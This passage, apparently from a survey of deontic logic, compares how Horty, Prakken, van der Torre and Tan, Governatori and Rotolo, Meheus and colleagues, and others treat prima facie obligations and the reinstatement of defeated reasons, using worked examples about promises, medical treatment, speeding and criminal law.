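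Each of the two bad arguments defeats the argument that would defeat the other. "Larry is rich because he is a lawyer" defeats the argument from his renting, which would otherwise defeat "Larry is rich because he lives in Brentwood". The Brentwood argument in turn defeats the argument from his being a public defender, which would otherwise defeat the lawyer argument. Horty's remedy is to evaluate arguments while constructing them and to discard a defeated argument at once, so that it cannot affect any others.

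Prakken replies that this remedy already assumes that reinstatement is wrong. We can immediately discard the argument based on Larry's being a lawyer only if it does not matter whether the argument that defeated it is later defeated.

### Prakken's reply

Prakken agrees with Horty about Tweety, Jeff and Larry but blames the way Horty writes down the information. Prakken would change the first generalisation to "Microsoft employees are millionaires, unless they are exceptional Microsoft employees" and add that new employees are exceptional in this respect. Jeff's membership of department X then makes him an exceptional new employee, so the second generalisation does not apply to him. But he is still a new employee, so he remains an exception to the first. The logic keeps reinstatement, but the premises no longer have the form to which it applies.

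Larry's case works the same way. Being a public defender makes him an exception among lawyers, and renting makes him an exception among Brentwood residents. Both arguments that he is rich fail, and the two arguments that he is not rich stand.

Prakken wants to keep reinstatement because it gives the right answer in other cases, such as one about sentencing. Suppose that the acceptable sentence for theft is at most six years in prison, at most three if the thief stole out of poverty, and more than four if the theft took place during a riot. The riot rule has priority over the poverty rule, which has priority over the general one. Prakken thinks a poor person who steals during a riot should be sentenced to between four and six years.

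The original chain about killing did not provide a case like this. The riot rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so the six-year maximum can come only from the general rule, which must have become effective again. Prakken suggests that reasons about the severity of a punishment outweigh one another without blocking one another. One could still ask whether poverty has stopped counting altogether or remains a reason to choose four and a half years over six.

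In another of Prakken's cases, John testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim, Bob testifies that the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al testifies that the suspect did kill the victim. Al is more credible than Bob, who is more credible than John. Once Al has discredited Bob's statement, it seems reasonable to believe John about the stabbing, which Al did not mention. John's statement was evidence all along, unlike the generalisation about Microsoft employees, which never applied as evidence to a new recruit.

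But if we may add an exception whenever reinstatement gives a bad result, no example can count against reinstatement. Prakken sees this danger and asks for general principles about when to add an exception. One such principle is that statistics about a narrower group replace statistics about a wider group that contains it. Even with good principles, the logic does not determine which kind of case we have. Someone must first decide whether the narrower fact blocks the wider rule or outweighs it, much as someone had to decide whether the council's ban on fences was meant for people with dogs.

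### Two obligations to pay

Horty's case about Jeff concerns what is likely, but an obligation can have the same structure. Suppose a professional association has three rules about subscriptions. Members ought to pay at least £1,000 a year, new members ought to pay less than £500, and new members in London ought to pay at least £500. RIO implies that a new member in London ought to pay at least £1,000. This is wrong, because the rate for established members does not apply to her and £600 would be enough. Horty's objection therefore holds for obligations when the narrower rule marks out an exception.

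Now suppose the promiser has promised to give her friend £1,000 on Friday. She then finds that if she gives away £500 or more, she will be unable to pay her rent. The rent matters more, so she ought to give him less than £500. But on Thursday thieves rob him abroad, and he needs at least £500 to get home, which matters more than the rent. The three amounts are the same as the association's. If we charge 1 for breaking the promise, 2 for failing to pay the rent and 4 for leaving him stranded, the totals are:

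| She gives him | Broken promise | Unpaid rent | Stranded friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less than £500 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| £500 to £999 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| £1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

She ought to give him the full £1,000, as RIO implies. Once she cannot pay the rent anyway, the rent no longer counts against keeping her promise. Horty's objection fails here because the promise was in force throughout, which makes the case more like John's testimony than the generalisation about Microsoft employees.

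However, this assumes that all failures to pay the rent are equally bad. That would be true if the landlord charged a fixed penalty for any shortfall. But if each missing pound makes her debt harder to clear, the rent is still a reason to stop at £500. Suppose the larger shortfall has a badness of 4 and the smaller one 2. Giving £1,000 then has a total badness of 4, and giving £500 has a total of 3 because it also breaks part of the promise. She therefore ought to give £500, and she still owes her friend the rest. His emergency outweighs the rent for the £500 he needs, but the rent still outweighs the promise for every pound beyond that. Milder force against the weak attacker was permissible for the same reason, since the danger still justified some injury after the third rule had excluded killing.

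Reinstatement can therefore fail for prima facie obligations too. It holds in the simple formula because the formula only distinguishes acts that fulfil the stronger obligation from acts that do not. If acts can serve the reason behind that obligation to different degrees, then even after the obligation is defeated, enough of the reason may remain to override the weaker one.

### Obligations under uncertainty

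Parent and van der Torre report that van der Torre and Tan also deny reinstatement for obligations under uncertainty, which depend on what is likely given the agent's information. They give no example, but a medical case makes the claim plausible.

A doctor has a patient with a fever, which is due to illness X with a probability of 90 per cent and to illness Y with a probability of 10 per cent. Drug A cures X but does serious harm to someone with Y. Drug C cures Y and does nothing for X. Let a cure be worth 10, harm −10 and no effect 0. The doctor's obligations change as she learns more:

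- At first, A has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and C has an expected value of 1. She ought to give A.
- A test comes back positive, so Y now has a probability of 90 per cent. The value of A falls to −8 and that of C rises to 9. She ought to give C and not A.
- She then finds out that the patient has a dangerous allergy to C, which brings its value down to −20. She ought not to give C.

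RIO implies that she should now go back to A. But she should give neither drug, because doing nothing is worth 0 and A is still worth −8. RI fails for the same reason, because her refusal to give C is no reason to give A.

The positive test provided a better option and removed the grounds for giving A, which depended on the fever probably being X. The allergy rules out C but does not change the test result. In Pollock's terms, the test both rebuts and undercuts the case for A, and the allergy affects only the rebuttal.

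A defender of Ross can reply that the doctor never had a separate duty to give A. Her duty was always to do what would probably help the patient, and giving A was only what that duty required on Monday's evidence. This seems right, and it limits the damage to Ross's theory, since his basic duties do not depend on test results. But then we cannot apply RIO to every true statement of the form O(a|b), because some describe a duty and others describe what a duty requires given the available information.

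Parent and van der Torre make a related argument, using an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that reasoning by cases may be invalid when the conditions concern what someone knows or expects. Suppose that a country ought to be disarmed if there is going to be a nuclear war, and ought to be disarmed if there is not. Reasoning by cases implies that it ought to be disarmed whatever happens. But if it will have peace if and only if it is armed, it ought to be armed. The reasoning fails because being armed can affect which case comes about.

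### Can a contested argument block another?

In the chains so far, something clearly defeats the stronger obligation. But often two considerations conflict and neither prevails. It then matters whether the contested obligation can still override a weaker one.

In Prakken's example, Dixon is a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests equally strongly that he is not. Pacifists tend not to own guns. The example also assumes that people in Chicago, where Dixon lives, tend to own guns, but that this tendency is weaker. Under Horty's method, the argument that Dixon is a pacifist is discarded at once because it ties with its rival, which leaves no reason to doubt that he owns a gun. Prakken finds this self-defeating, because a method meant to be especially cautious accepts a conclusion that less cautious methods leave open. The logicians David Makinson and Karl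 Schlechta had discussed such cases in 1991 under the name "zombie paths", in which an argument that only ties with its rival is not accepted but can still cast doubt on other arguments.

Logicians call the first treatment **ambiguity blocking** because it confines the tie to the point where the arguments conflict. They call the second **ambiguity propagation** because it lets the uncertainty spread to whatever depends on that point. In *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Rotolo (2023) extend both treatments to defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based system for deriving obligations and permissions. They argue that criminal law needs both.

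In one of their examples, one piece of evidence indicates that the accused was responsible for some harm, and an equally good piece indicates that she was not. If she was responsible, she is guilty; otherwise, the law presumes that she is not. Someone wrongly accused is entitled to compensation. Ambiguity blocking disregards the evidence of responsibility, so the presumption of innocence correctly yields a verdict of not guilty. But by the same reasoning, the verdict then entitles her to compensation, although the evidence that she was responsible is as good as the evidence that she was not. With ambiguity propagation, the contested evidence still counts against her innocence, so neither compensation nor acquittal follows.

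Governatori and Rotolo therefore let each rule specify how firmly its conditions must be established. The acquittal can rest on ambiguity blocking, while the compensation rule can require that her innocence hold under ambiguity propagation. They cite earlier work that links blocking to the preponderance of evidence and propagation to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law in England and Wales makes a similar distinction. The Court of Appeal can quash a conviction because it is unsafe, but since 2014 the statutory scheme has paid compensation only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence.

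Their other main example concerns obligations directly. In 2019 the Italian government banned *Sea-Watch 3*, a charity's ship carrying migrants it had rescued at sea, from Italian waters. After a two-week standoff the captain, Carola Rackete, entered the port of Lampedusa, and the police arrested her. She argued that the international law of the sea required her to complete the rescue. A judge later agreed, held that international law prevailed over the government's decree, and ordered her release.

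Governatori and Rotolo ask what would have followed if nothing had settled which law prevailed. One norm would support the captain's obligation to complete the rescue and another would support an obligation not to, so neither obligation could be derived. Lawyers commonly hold that the criminal law permits whatever it does not forbid, so she would be permitted either to complete the rescue or to refuse. If it were also a crime for an official to force a ship to carry out a rescue that it may refuse, an official who ordered her into port would go to prison, even though there was a good argument that she was obliged to go there.

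This is unfair to the official, and it conflicts with the principle that doubts in criminal matters should favour the accused. The principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted exists to protect people from punishment, but here it helps to convict someone. Governatori and Rotolo propose that when a punishment depends on a permission, some norm must grant that permission explicitly. In other cases, the absence of a prohibition is enough. On this proposal, an unresolved obligation to rescue does not bind the captain but is still enough to protect the official.

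The same choice arises for the promiser. Suppose she stops at the accident, and an injured man tells her to leave him alone. He may be making a clear-headed decision that she ought to respect, or he may be confused from a blow to the head. She has a strong reason to help him and a strong reason not to, and she cannot tell which is stronger. With ambiguity blocking, she has no obligation to help, so nothing overrides her promise, and she ought to go to lunch. That seems much too quick, because a trivial promise should not decide what she does when she does not know whether she ought to be saving someone's life.

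If she knew instead that the two reasons were exactly equal, they would cancel out, and the promise could reasonably break the tie. Using the charges from the flood example, suppose that helping against his will and leaving him without help each carry a charge of 2. Going to lunch then has a charge of 2, while helping him has a charge of 3 because it also breaks the promise. But people facing a hard choice rarely know this. Usually they cannot say which reason is stronger, and a small additional reason on one side does not change that. Until she knows more, the contested duty to help should keep blocking her promise, and she should stay with him and try to find out whether he means what he says.

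## How do formal theories work out which obligation binds?

A table that assigns a penalty to each unmet obligation gives sensible answers about the promise and the flood, but someone has to set the penalties beforehand. Deontic logicians prefer to start from a list of obligations and derive which one binds. Most of their theories agree about Ross's accident, but they differ on what makes one obligation stronger than another, what to conclude when neither is stronger, and whether an overridden obligation can bind again.

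### Ranks for pairs of situations

In the 1998 update semantics of van der Torre and Tan, a state assigns a rank to each ordered pair of situations. The rank of the pair (v, w) is the strength of the strongest obligation that favours w over v, or 0 if there is none, so every rank starts at 0.

Accepting O(a|b) raises some of these ranks. It concerns only situations in which b is the case. Call a step from a situation without a to one with a an improvement, and a step the other way a decline. The update then has two stages:

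1. Find the lowest rank among the declines and call it n.
2. Raise every improvement to at least n + 1, leaving alone any that already rank higher.

If some decline still has rank 0, n is 0 and the improvements get rank 1. If earlier obligations favour every decline, n is at least 1 and the new obligation gets a higher rank. O(a|b) holds in a state if accepting it again would change nothing, which means that every improvement ranks above the lowest-ranked decline.

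Van der Torre and Tan's main example has three rules for drivers:

- You should not speed.
- If there will be a disaster unless you speed, you should speed.
- If you speed, you should speed safely.

The first rule gives rank 1 to every step from speeding to not speeding. The second rule applies only when a disaster threatens. In those situations the declines are steps from speeding to driving slowly, which already have rank 1 from the first rule. So n is 1, and the step from driving slowly to speeding gets rank 2. No rule favours unsafe speeding over safe speeding, so the third rule conflicts with no other rule, and the step from unsafe to safe speeding gets rank 1.

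The driver therefore ought to speed when a disaster threatens, because the reasons for speeding outweigh the reasons against it by 2 to 1. The ban on speeding still holds at weekends, since no rule favours speeding just because it is the weekend.

The order of the rules seems to matter, because a later obligation gets the higher rank when it conflicts directly with an earlier one. If the driver accepts the disaster rule first, it gets rank 1. The general ban then also gets rank 1, because most steps from driving slowly to speeding still have rank 0. The two rules tie when a disaster threatens, so the disaster rule no longer holds. Van der Torre and Tan therefore try every order of the premises. They discard any order in which one of the premises fails to hold at the end, and accept a conclusion only if it holds in all the remaining orders. Here, the remaining orders all put the general ban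 before the disaster rule, so the more specific rule is stronger even though nobody assigned it a priority.

### Speeding as a violation and as an exception

Facts do not change the ranks. They reduce the set of situations that are still open to the driver. He violates an actual obligation if, for each situation still open to him, he could earlier have brought about another that the ranks favour, in the sense that the step to it has a higher rank than the step back. Circumstances outside his control stay fixed in this comparison. The test gives these verdicts:

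| What the driver does | Threat of disaster | Alternative to compare | Rank for the alternative | Rank against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speeds safely | none | drive slowly | 1 | 0 | violation |
| speeds safely | outside his control | drive slowly | 1 | 2 | exception |
| speeds unsafely | outside his control | speed safely | 1 | 0 | violation |
| drives slowly | outside his control | speed safely | 2 | 1 | violation |
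| speeds safely | he caused it | drive slowly, with no threat | 1 | 0 | violation |

The rule about speeding safely does not excuse speeding. It ranks safe speeding above unsafe speeding but does not rank any speeding above driving slowly, so the ban's rank of 1 remains unopposed. In the second row, the disaster rule opposes the ban, which makes the same conduct an exception. The driver still breaks his prima facie obligation, since the ban's rank of 1 has not gone back to 0.

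Deriving strength from specificity works less well for promises. Suppose the promiser learns that a cake is burning at home and she cannot both save it and meet her friend. If she accepts the rule about the cake after the promise, the cake gets rank 2 and she ought to abandon her friend. If she accepts it before the promise, both get rank 1, the rule about the cake fails to hold, and the definition discards that order. So the cake wins, although Ross would say that the promise matters more. The promise can win only if the logic drops the claim that a burning cake gives her an obligation to go home. Van der Torre and Tan mention adding up utilities as an extension they were investigating, which might remove this difficulty.

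Ties between obligations have two different results. If a window ought to be closed when it rains and open when the sun shines, both rules have rank 1 on a day with rain and sun, and the logic doesn't settle which one binds. But if two unconditional obligations contradict each other, then in any order of the premises the later one gets rank 2 and the earlier one fails, so no order survives. A conclusion follows if it holds in every surviving order, so when there are none, every conclusion follows. Someone who had promised one person that she would sell her house and another that she would not would therefore be obliged to do everything.

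### Reasons as default rules

John Horty proposes that reasons are the premises of default rules. A default rule X → Y allows us to conclude Y from X as long as nothing prevents it. Default logic is therefore nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can take away an old conclusion. Priorities among the rules can come from specificity, reliability, authority or our own reasoning, as Horty explains in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*. His 2012 book, *Reasons as Defaults*, develops the proposal for moral and practical reasoning. In a review of the same title, Thomason (2012) considers the book clear enough to serve as an introduction to nonmonotonic logic.

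Ross's case needs two defaults. The promise default, P, is that if she promised, she meets her friend. The accident default, H, is that if there has been an accident, she helps and does not meet her friend. H has priority over P. The facts are that she promised and that there has been an accident.

A scenario is any set of defaults on which she might rely. Horty defines four notions, each relative to a scenario:

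- A default is **triggered** if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
- It is **conflicted** if those facts and conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- It is **defeated** if some stronger triggered default has a conclusion that contradicts its own.
- It is **binding** if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

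A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that bind relative to it. In the accident case, both defaults are triggered in every scenario, and H always defeats P.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither default | neither | P | H | no |
| P only | H | P | neither | no |
| H only | P | P | H | yes |
| P and H | both | P | neither | no |

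Only the scenario containing H is stable, so she ought to help and not meet her friend. The promise is still a reason because it is still the premise of a triggered default. In Horty's theory, then, triggered defaults represent Ross's prima facie obligations, and binding defaults represent his actual obligations.

Stability is not always enough. Given the default "if she stays at home, she stays at home", the scenario containing it is stable because the default supplies its own premise, although nothing else supports her staying at home. Horty therefore also requires that the defaults be grounded in the facts. Some sets of defaults have no stable scenario, for example when one default supports A and a stronger one supports not-A on the basis of A.

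Horty also allows defaults about priorities. One default could rank H above P. A second could rank P above H if her friend is waiting for insulin, and a third could give the second priority over the first. If he is waiting for insulin, the defaults then support ranking P above H, and she ought to go to him. The theory thus uses the same method to work out which reason is stronger and what she should do, but someone still has to write into the defaults how the need for insulin compares with the injuries.

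### Two bananas and a yacht

When neither of two conflicting defaults has priority, there are two stable scenarios. Thomson's promiser, for example, has promised one banana to C and another to D but can find only one, so she could rely on either promise. Horty says we might pick a scenario arbitrarily, conclude that she ought to do whatever at least one scenario supports, or conclude that she ought to do only what every scenario supports.

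These options match positions in the debate about moral dilemmas. If support from one scenario is enough, she ought to give C a banana and ought to give D a banana, as Williams and Marcus held, but it does not follow that she ought to do both. If she needs support from every scenario, she has neither of those obligations, as Thomson held, but she still ought to give the banana to C or D. Knoks's contributory model did not yield even this weaker obligation.

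Logicians call the conclusion that she ought to give it to one or the other a floating conclusion, because every scenario supports it but each for a different reason. Horty doubts that we should always accept such conclusions. In his example, a man wants to put a deposit on a yacht if he is going to inherit half a million dollars. His brother and sister are equally reliable. His brother says that he will inherit their mother's money and that their father's will go to the brother. His sister says that he will inherit their father's money instead of their mother's. He inherits half a million on either account, but because the accounts contradict each other, both may be wrong, and then he would lose the deposit.

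The doubt does not seem to apply to the banana case. Conflicting testimony suggests that a witness is mistaken, but conflicting promises do not suggest that either promise was never made. She bound herself to both people, so she should not eat the banana herself, whichever claim prevails.

### Can a defeated default return?

Horty's definition of defeat requires only that the stronger default be triggered. It need not bind. This decides both reinstatement patterns.

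RI fails when the promiser does not help. H then conflicts with the facts, so it cannot bind, but the accident still triggers it and it still defeats P. The only stable scenario is the empty one, and she has no obligation to meet her friend. RIO fails when we add a third default, with priority over H, that she does not help the victims if they are carrying an infection. This default defeats H, but H is still triggered and still defeats P. She ought not to help, and nothing follows about lunch. FC fails too. If there has been no accident, the defaults yield only that she meets her friend, and none of them supports preventing accidents.

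This agrees with Horty's 2001 objections to reinstatement, and it gives the right answer about Microsoft's new recruits, since the generalisation about employees stays defeated. It seems wrong about the promiser, because it implies that refusing to help would leave her free to spend the noon hour in bed. Horty's deontic logic of the early 1990s included RI, so he seems to have abandoned reinstatement since then.

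A defeated default can take effect again, however, if the default that defeated it is excluded. Horty allows some defaults to conclude that another default is excluded, which means that it cannot be triggered. In his military example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The major's order would normally defeat the captain's, but the colonel's order excludes it, so the captain's order binds.

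The same device represents release. If the promiser's friend phones to let her off, a default about his call takes P out of play, and her promise is no longer a reason. After the accident, the promise was still a reason but was overridden. Horty thinks that a default can take a stronger one out of play, which Pollock denied for beliefs. Release supports Horty's view, because a friend can cancel a solemn promise with a careless text message, whether or not the message outweighs the promise. A similar point bears on Dancy's particularism, which Horty discusses in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). A general default about promises can operate in ordinary cases and be out of play under duress, so a promise can count as a reason on some occasions and not on others even if there are general principles.

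A default that takes H out of play if she does not help would be the wrong way to restore RI, because taking a default out of play represents cancellation, and she is violating a duty that is still in force. She would have an obligation to meet her friend, but H would no longer be triggered, so the accident would give her no reason to help, and it would be hard to say what she had done wrong.

Removing a stronger default does not always restore the weaker one it overrode. Horty reinterprets the military example so that one mathematician reports a proof of a conjecture, a more reliable one reports a proof that it is false, and a third says that the second is too unreliable to be trusted. It would be absurd to then trust the first, who is even less reliable. Horty therefore adds a premise for such cases that whenever a default is excluded, so is every weaker one. That premise must be left out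 of the soldier's case, because the colonel's order concerns only the major's authority.

### Grounds of a duty and signs of one

*Prima facie obligation* (Asher and Bonevac, 1996) distinguishes constitutive from epistemic conditional obligations. According to a review of it, the condition of a constitutive obligation is a reason the obligation exists, while the condition of an epistemic one is only a reasonable indicator that there is an obligation. In "if she promised, she ought to go", the promise may be either a reason for the obligation or only an indicator of it.

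Suppose the promiser finds "noon, museum" in her diary. She may reasonably conclude that she ought to be at the museum at noon, but her obligation comes from the promise, and the entry is only evidence that she made one. If she then remembers writing the entry as a note about opening hours, it gives her no reason to go. If she instead remembers the promise but has to stop and help at an accident, the entry is no longer good evidence that she actually ought to go, but the promise still gives her a reason to.

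In Asher and Bonevac's logic, the epistemic obligation follows nonmonotonically from the constitutive one. A promise normally grounds an obligation, so someone who knows only that she promised may conclude that she ought to go, and withdraw the conclusion on learning more. The constitutive obligation does not follow from the epistemic one in the same way, as the diary entry illustrates. The logic interprets conditionals using selection functions, which take a condition and pick out the situations in which to check whether the rest of the sentence is true. The rest of the sentence therefore need not be true in every situation where the condition holds.

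In these terms, the doctor's obligation to give drug A to a patient with a fever was epistemic, and the duty to help the patient was constitutive.

*Against Conditional Obligation* (Bonevac 1998) argues that the meaning of O(a|b), the notation for conditional obligation, should come from the meanings of "ought" and "if". Most deontic logics treat the notation as basic, but anyone who understands those two words understands "if you promised, you ought to go". Bonevac thinks we no longer need a special operator once we recognise that sentences about obligation are defeasible. He accepts O(a|b) as a convenient shorthand, but objects that a theory which treats it as basic leaves the connection between obligation and "if" unexplained.

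Morreau (1996), in *Prima facie and seeming duties*, starts from Ross's general principles, such as the principle that keeping a promise tends to be a duty. He writes them as conditionals about all acts of a certain kind and derives **seeming duties** from them. A seeming duty is what a moral code leads us to think we ought to do in a particular case. It can disappear as we learn more, because a more specific principle overrides a general one. Two principles can also produce a dilemma. The general principles remain true even when a seeming duty disappears. If someone who has promised to go to lunch comes across an accident, it no longer seems that she ought to go to lunch, but keeping a promise still tends to be a duty.

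Ross warned readers not to confuse a prima facie duty with a duty that merely appears to exist, and Morreau's vocabulary distinguishes the two. That vocabulary also matches a role Ross gave his principles, helping people find out what they ought to do.

One of Morreau's examples concerns whether you should have a napkin on your lap while eating asparagus. The rule about asparagus makes an exception to the ban on eating with your fingers, but the rule about napkins should still apply. A logic would get this wrong if it treated a meal of asparagus as so exceptional that no ordinary rule of manners applied to it. Horty's theory avoids this mistake because the asparagus default contradicts only the default about fingers, so the one about napkins still binds. The update semantics also avoids it, because the rule about asparagus adds no rank in favour of doing without a napkin.

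### Actual unless the premises prevent it

All these theories need a ranking of obligations, whether it comes from specificity, explicit priorities or a notion of what is normal. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, by Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, presents a logic that needs no ranking. It builds on work by Lou Goble and uses two operators, which we can read as "prima facie ought" and "actually ought". In the model, an agent is subject to several normative standards, each of which accepts certain situations. Something is prima facie obligatory if, for at least one standard, it holds in every situation that standard accepts. It is actually obligatory if this is true for every standard.

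A prima facie obligation to do A and another to do B do not then yield a prima facie obligation to do both, since the two may belong to different standards. This prevents two conflicting promises from implying an obligation to do the impossible, but it also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. He surely ought to perform alternative service, but this does not follow, because the two obligations may come from different standards.

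The remedy of Meheus and colleagues is an **adaptive logic**, which assumes that every prima facie obligation is also actual until the premises imply a conflict. Actual obligations combine freely. The reasoner records the assumption behind each step and withdraws the step if the assumption proves false. In their main example, Johnson faces three prima facie obligations:

- to pay taxes, and to fight in the army or perform alternative service
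- not to pay taxes and not to fight
- to pay taxes or give to charity

From the first two it follows that Johnson prima facie ought to fight or perform alternative service, and prima facie ought not to fight. The reasoner assumes that both obligations are actual and concludes that he actually ought to perform alternative service. She might also assume that his obligation to pay taxes is actual, but she withdraws that assumption because the premises also imply an obligation not to pay them. For the same reason, she cannot combine "do not pay taxes" with "pay taxes or give to charity" to conclude that he ought to give to charity. If his girlfriend then convinces him that he ought not to perform alternative service, the reasoner withdraws the conclusion about service too.

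The logic also handles conflicts in which any two of the obligations are compatible. Bob has promised to invite John to his party, promised to invite Peter, and promised his girlfriend not to invite both. He can keep any two promises but not all three. Because the logic is cautious about doubtful obligations, it treats none of the three as actual.

The accident shows the limits of a logic that does not rank obligations. The promiser prima facie ought to meet her friend and prima facie ought to help the injured, but she cannot do both. Because these obligations conflict, neither becomes actual in the basic adaptive logic, so under that logic she has no actual obligation to help. An extension mentioned in the paper would add that she ought to do one or the other, and related logics take account of preferences among obligations. But Ross's actual duty is the one that prevails over its rivals,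 while in the basic logic a duty is actual only if it has no serious rival.

### Outweighing a reason and withdrawing a conclusion

In *On Prima Facie Obligations and Nonmonotonicity*, Hurtig (2007) objects to using nonmonotonic logic for prima facie obligations at all. Donald Nute and Xiaochang Yu had suggested that a defeasible deontic logic might attract moral philosophers and lawyers. Hurtig agrees that such a logic may help with some of the paradoxes of deontic logic, but thinks it misdescribes what happens when one reason outweighs another.

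Hurtig denies that an overridden promise is defeated in the sense that nonmonotonic logic studies. In that kind of defeat, we withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. When the promiser comes across the accident, she does not withdraw the claim that her promise gives her a reason to go. On Hurtig's account, a reason is a relation between a fact, an agent and an act, and the accident leaves that relation unchanged. It changes only what she ought to do overall. The fact that some reasons override others does not settle whether reasons can also lapse, which is a question for the theory of practical reason.

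On this view, the step from reasons to obligations need not be nonmonotonic either. We can state it as a strict rule: if someone has a reason to do something, and has no stronger reason not to do it, she ought to do it. Hurtig adds that the rule may also need to require that she have no equally strong reason against it. The accident gives her a stronger reason not to go to lunch, so the rule no longer applies to her lunch. This is not an exception to the rule, and she need not take anything back.

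Cases with complete information support Hurtig. If the promiser knows about both the promise and the accident from the outset, she never concludes that she ought to go to lunch, so she has no conclusion to withdraw. Yet her promise is overridden, and she owes her friend an apology. The table of charges for the flood also lists every situation in advance, so the promise is overridden by comparison rather than by new information.

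The best reply is that people seldom have complete information. On her way to the museum, the promiser cannot verify that she has no stronger reason to be elsewhere. She assumes she has none, concludes that she ought to go, and gives up that conclusion when she sees the accident. Bonevac describes obligation sentences as ones that some information may warrant and further information may defeat. Nonmonotonic logic therefore describes how she reaches a verdict from the reasons she knows, and Hurtig's strict rule depends on an assumption that could only come from such reasoning.

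Horty's theory allows for both points. Learning of the accident triggers a new default and leaves the promise default triggered, so she keeps her reason to meet her friend but can no longer conclude that she ought to. If he releases her instead, she loses the reason as well, because Horty chose to let one default exclude another from consideration. Hurtig asks for a separate argument for that choice, which is a substantive claim about practical reason. The case of release provides one, since it is hard to deny that a promise stops giving a reason when the promisee gives it up.

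Hurtig's objection does count against any theory that gives only final verdicts. Such a theory treats someone who broke her promise because she stopped at an accident the same as someone whose friend released her from the promise, so it cannot explain why only the first should apologise. To represent Ross's view, a logic has to record overridden reasons, as Horty does with triggered defaults and the update semantics does with ranks.

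### Which patterns hold in which system

The three patterns use the notation O(a|b), which some of these theories lack. In Horty's default logic, we can read it to mean that a follows when we add b to the facts. Hansson's logic lacks RI, and a variation on the flood example shows that it lacks RIO as well. In this variation, the best situation with both a flood and bathers below the sluice is one in which she leaves the sluice shut and stays at home. Her promise, her duty to stop the flood and her duty to the bathers can all hold, since each concerns only the best situations under its own condition. But she has no obligation to meet her friend when there are both a flood and bathers.

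Van der Torre shows that RI and FC hold for his ranking of situations by priority. The charges for the bathers order situations in the same way, and they confirm RIO.

The basic adaptive logic has no operator for conditional obligation. We also cannot test RI by adding the premise that she is unable to open the sluice. If we write this premise the way Meheus and colleagues write the impossibility of saving two drowning twins, it contradicts her prima facie obligation to open the sluice, and every conclusion follows. The results in Asher and Bonevac's logic and in Morreau's would depend on which situations count as normal when someone violates the stronger obligation.

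| System | RI | RIO | FC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson's logic (1969) | no | no | yes, for unconditional obligations |
| Horty's early deontic logic (1993–94) | yes | no | no |
| Horty's binding defaults | no | no | no |
| Van der Torre's ranking by priority (1997) | yes | yes | yes |
| Van der Torre's two rankings, for rules with exceptions (1997) | no | no | no |
| Van der Torre and Tan's update semantics (1998) | yes | yes | no |
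| Asher and Bonevac's logic (1996) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Morreau's seeming duties (1996) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Meheus and colleagues' adaptive logic | not expressible | not expressible | not expressible |
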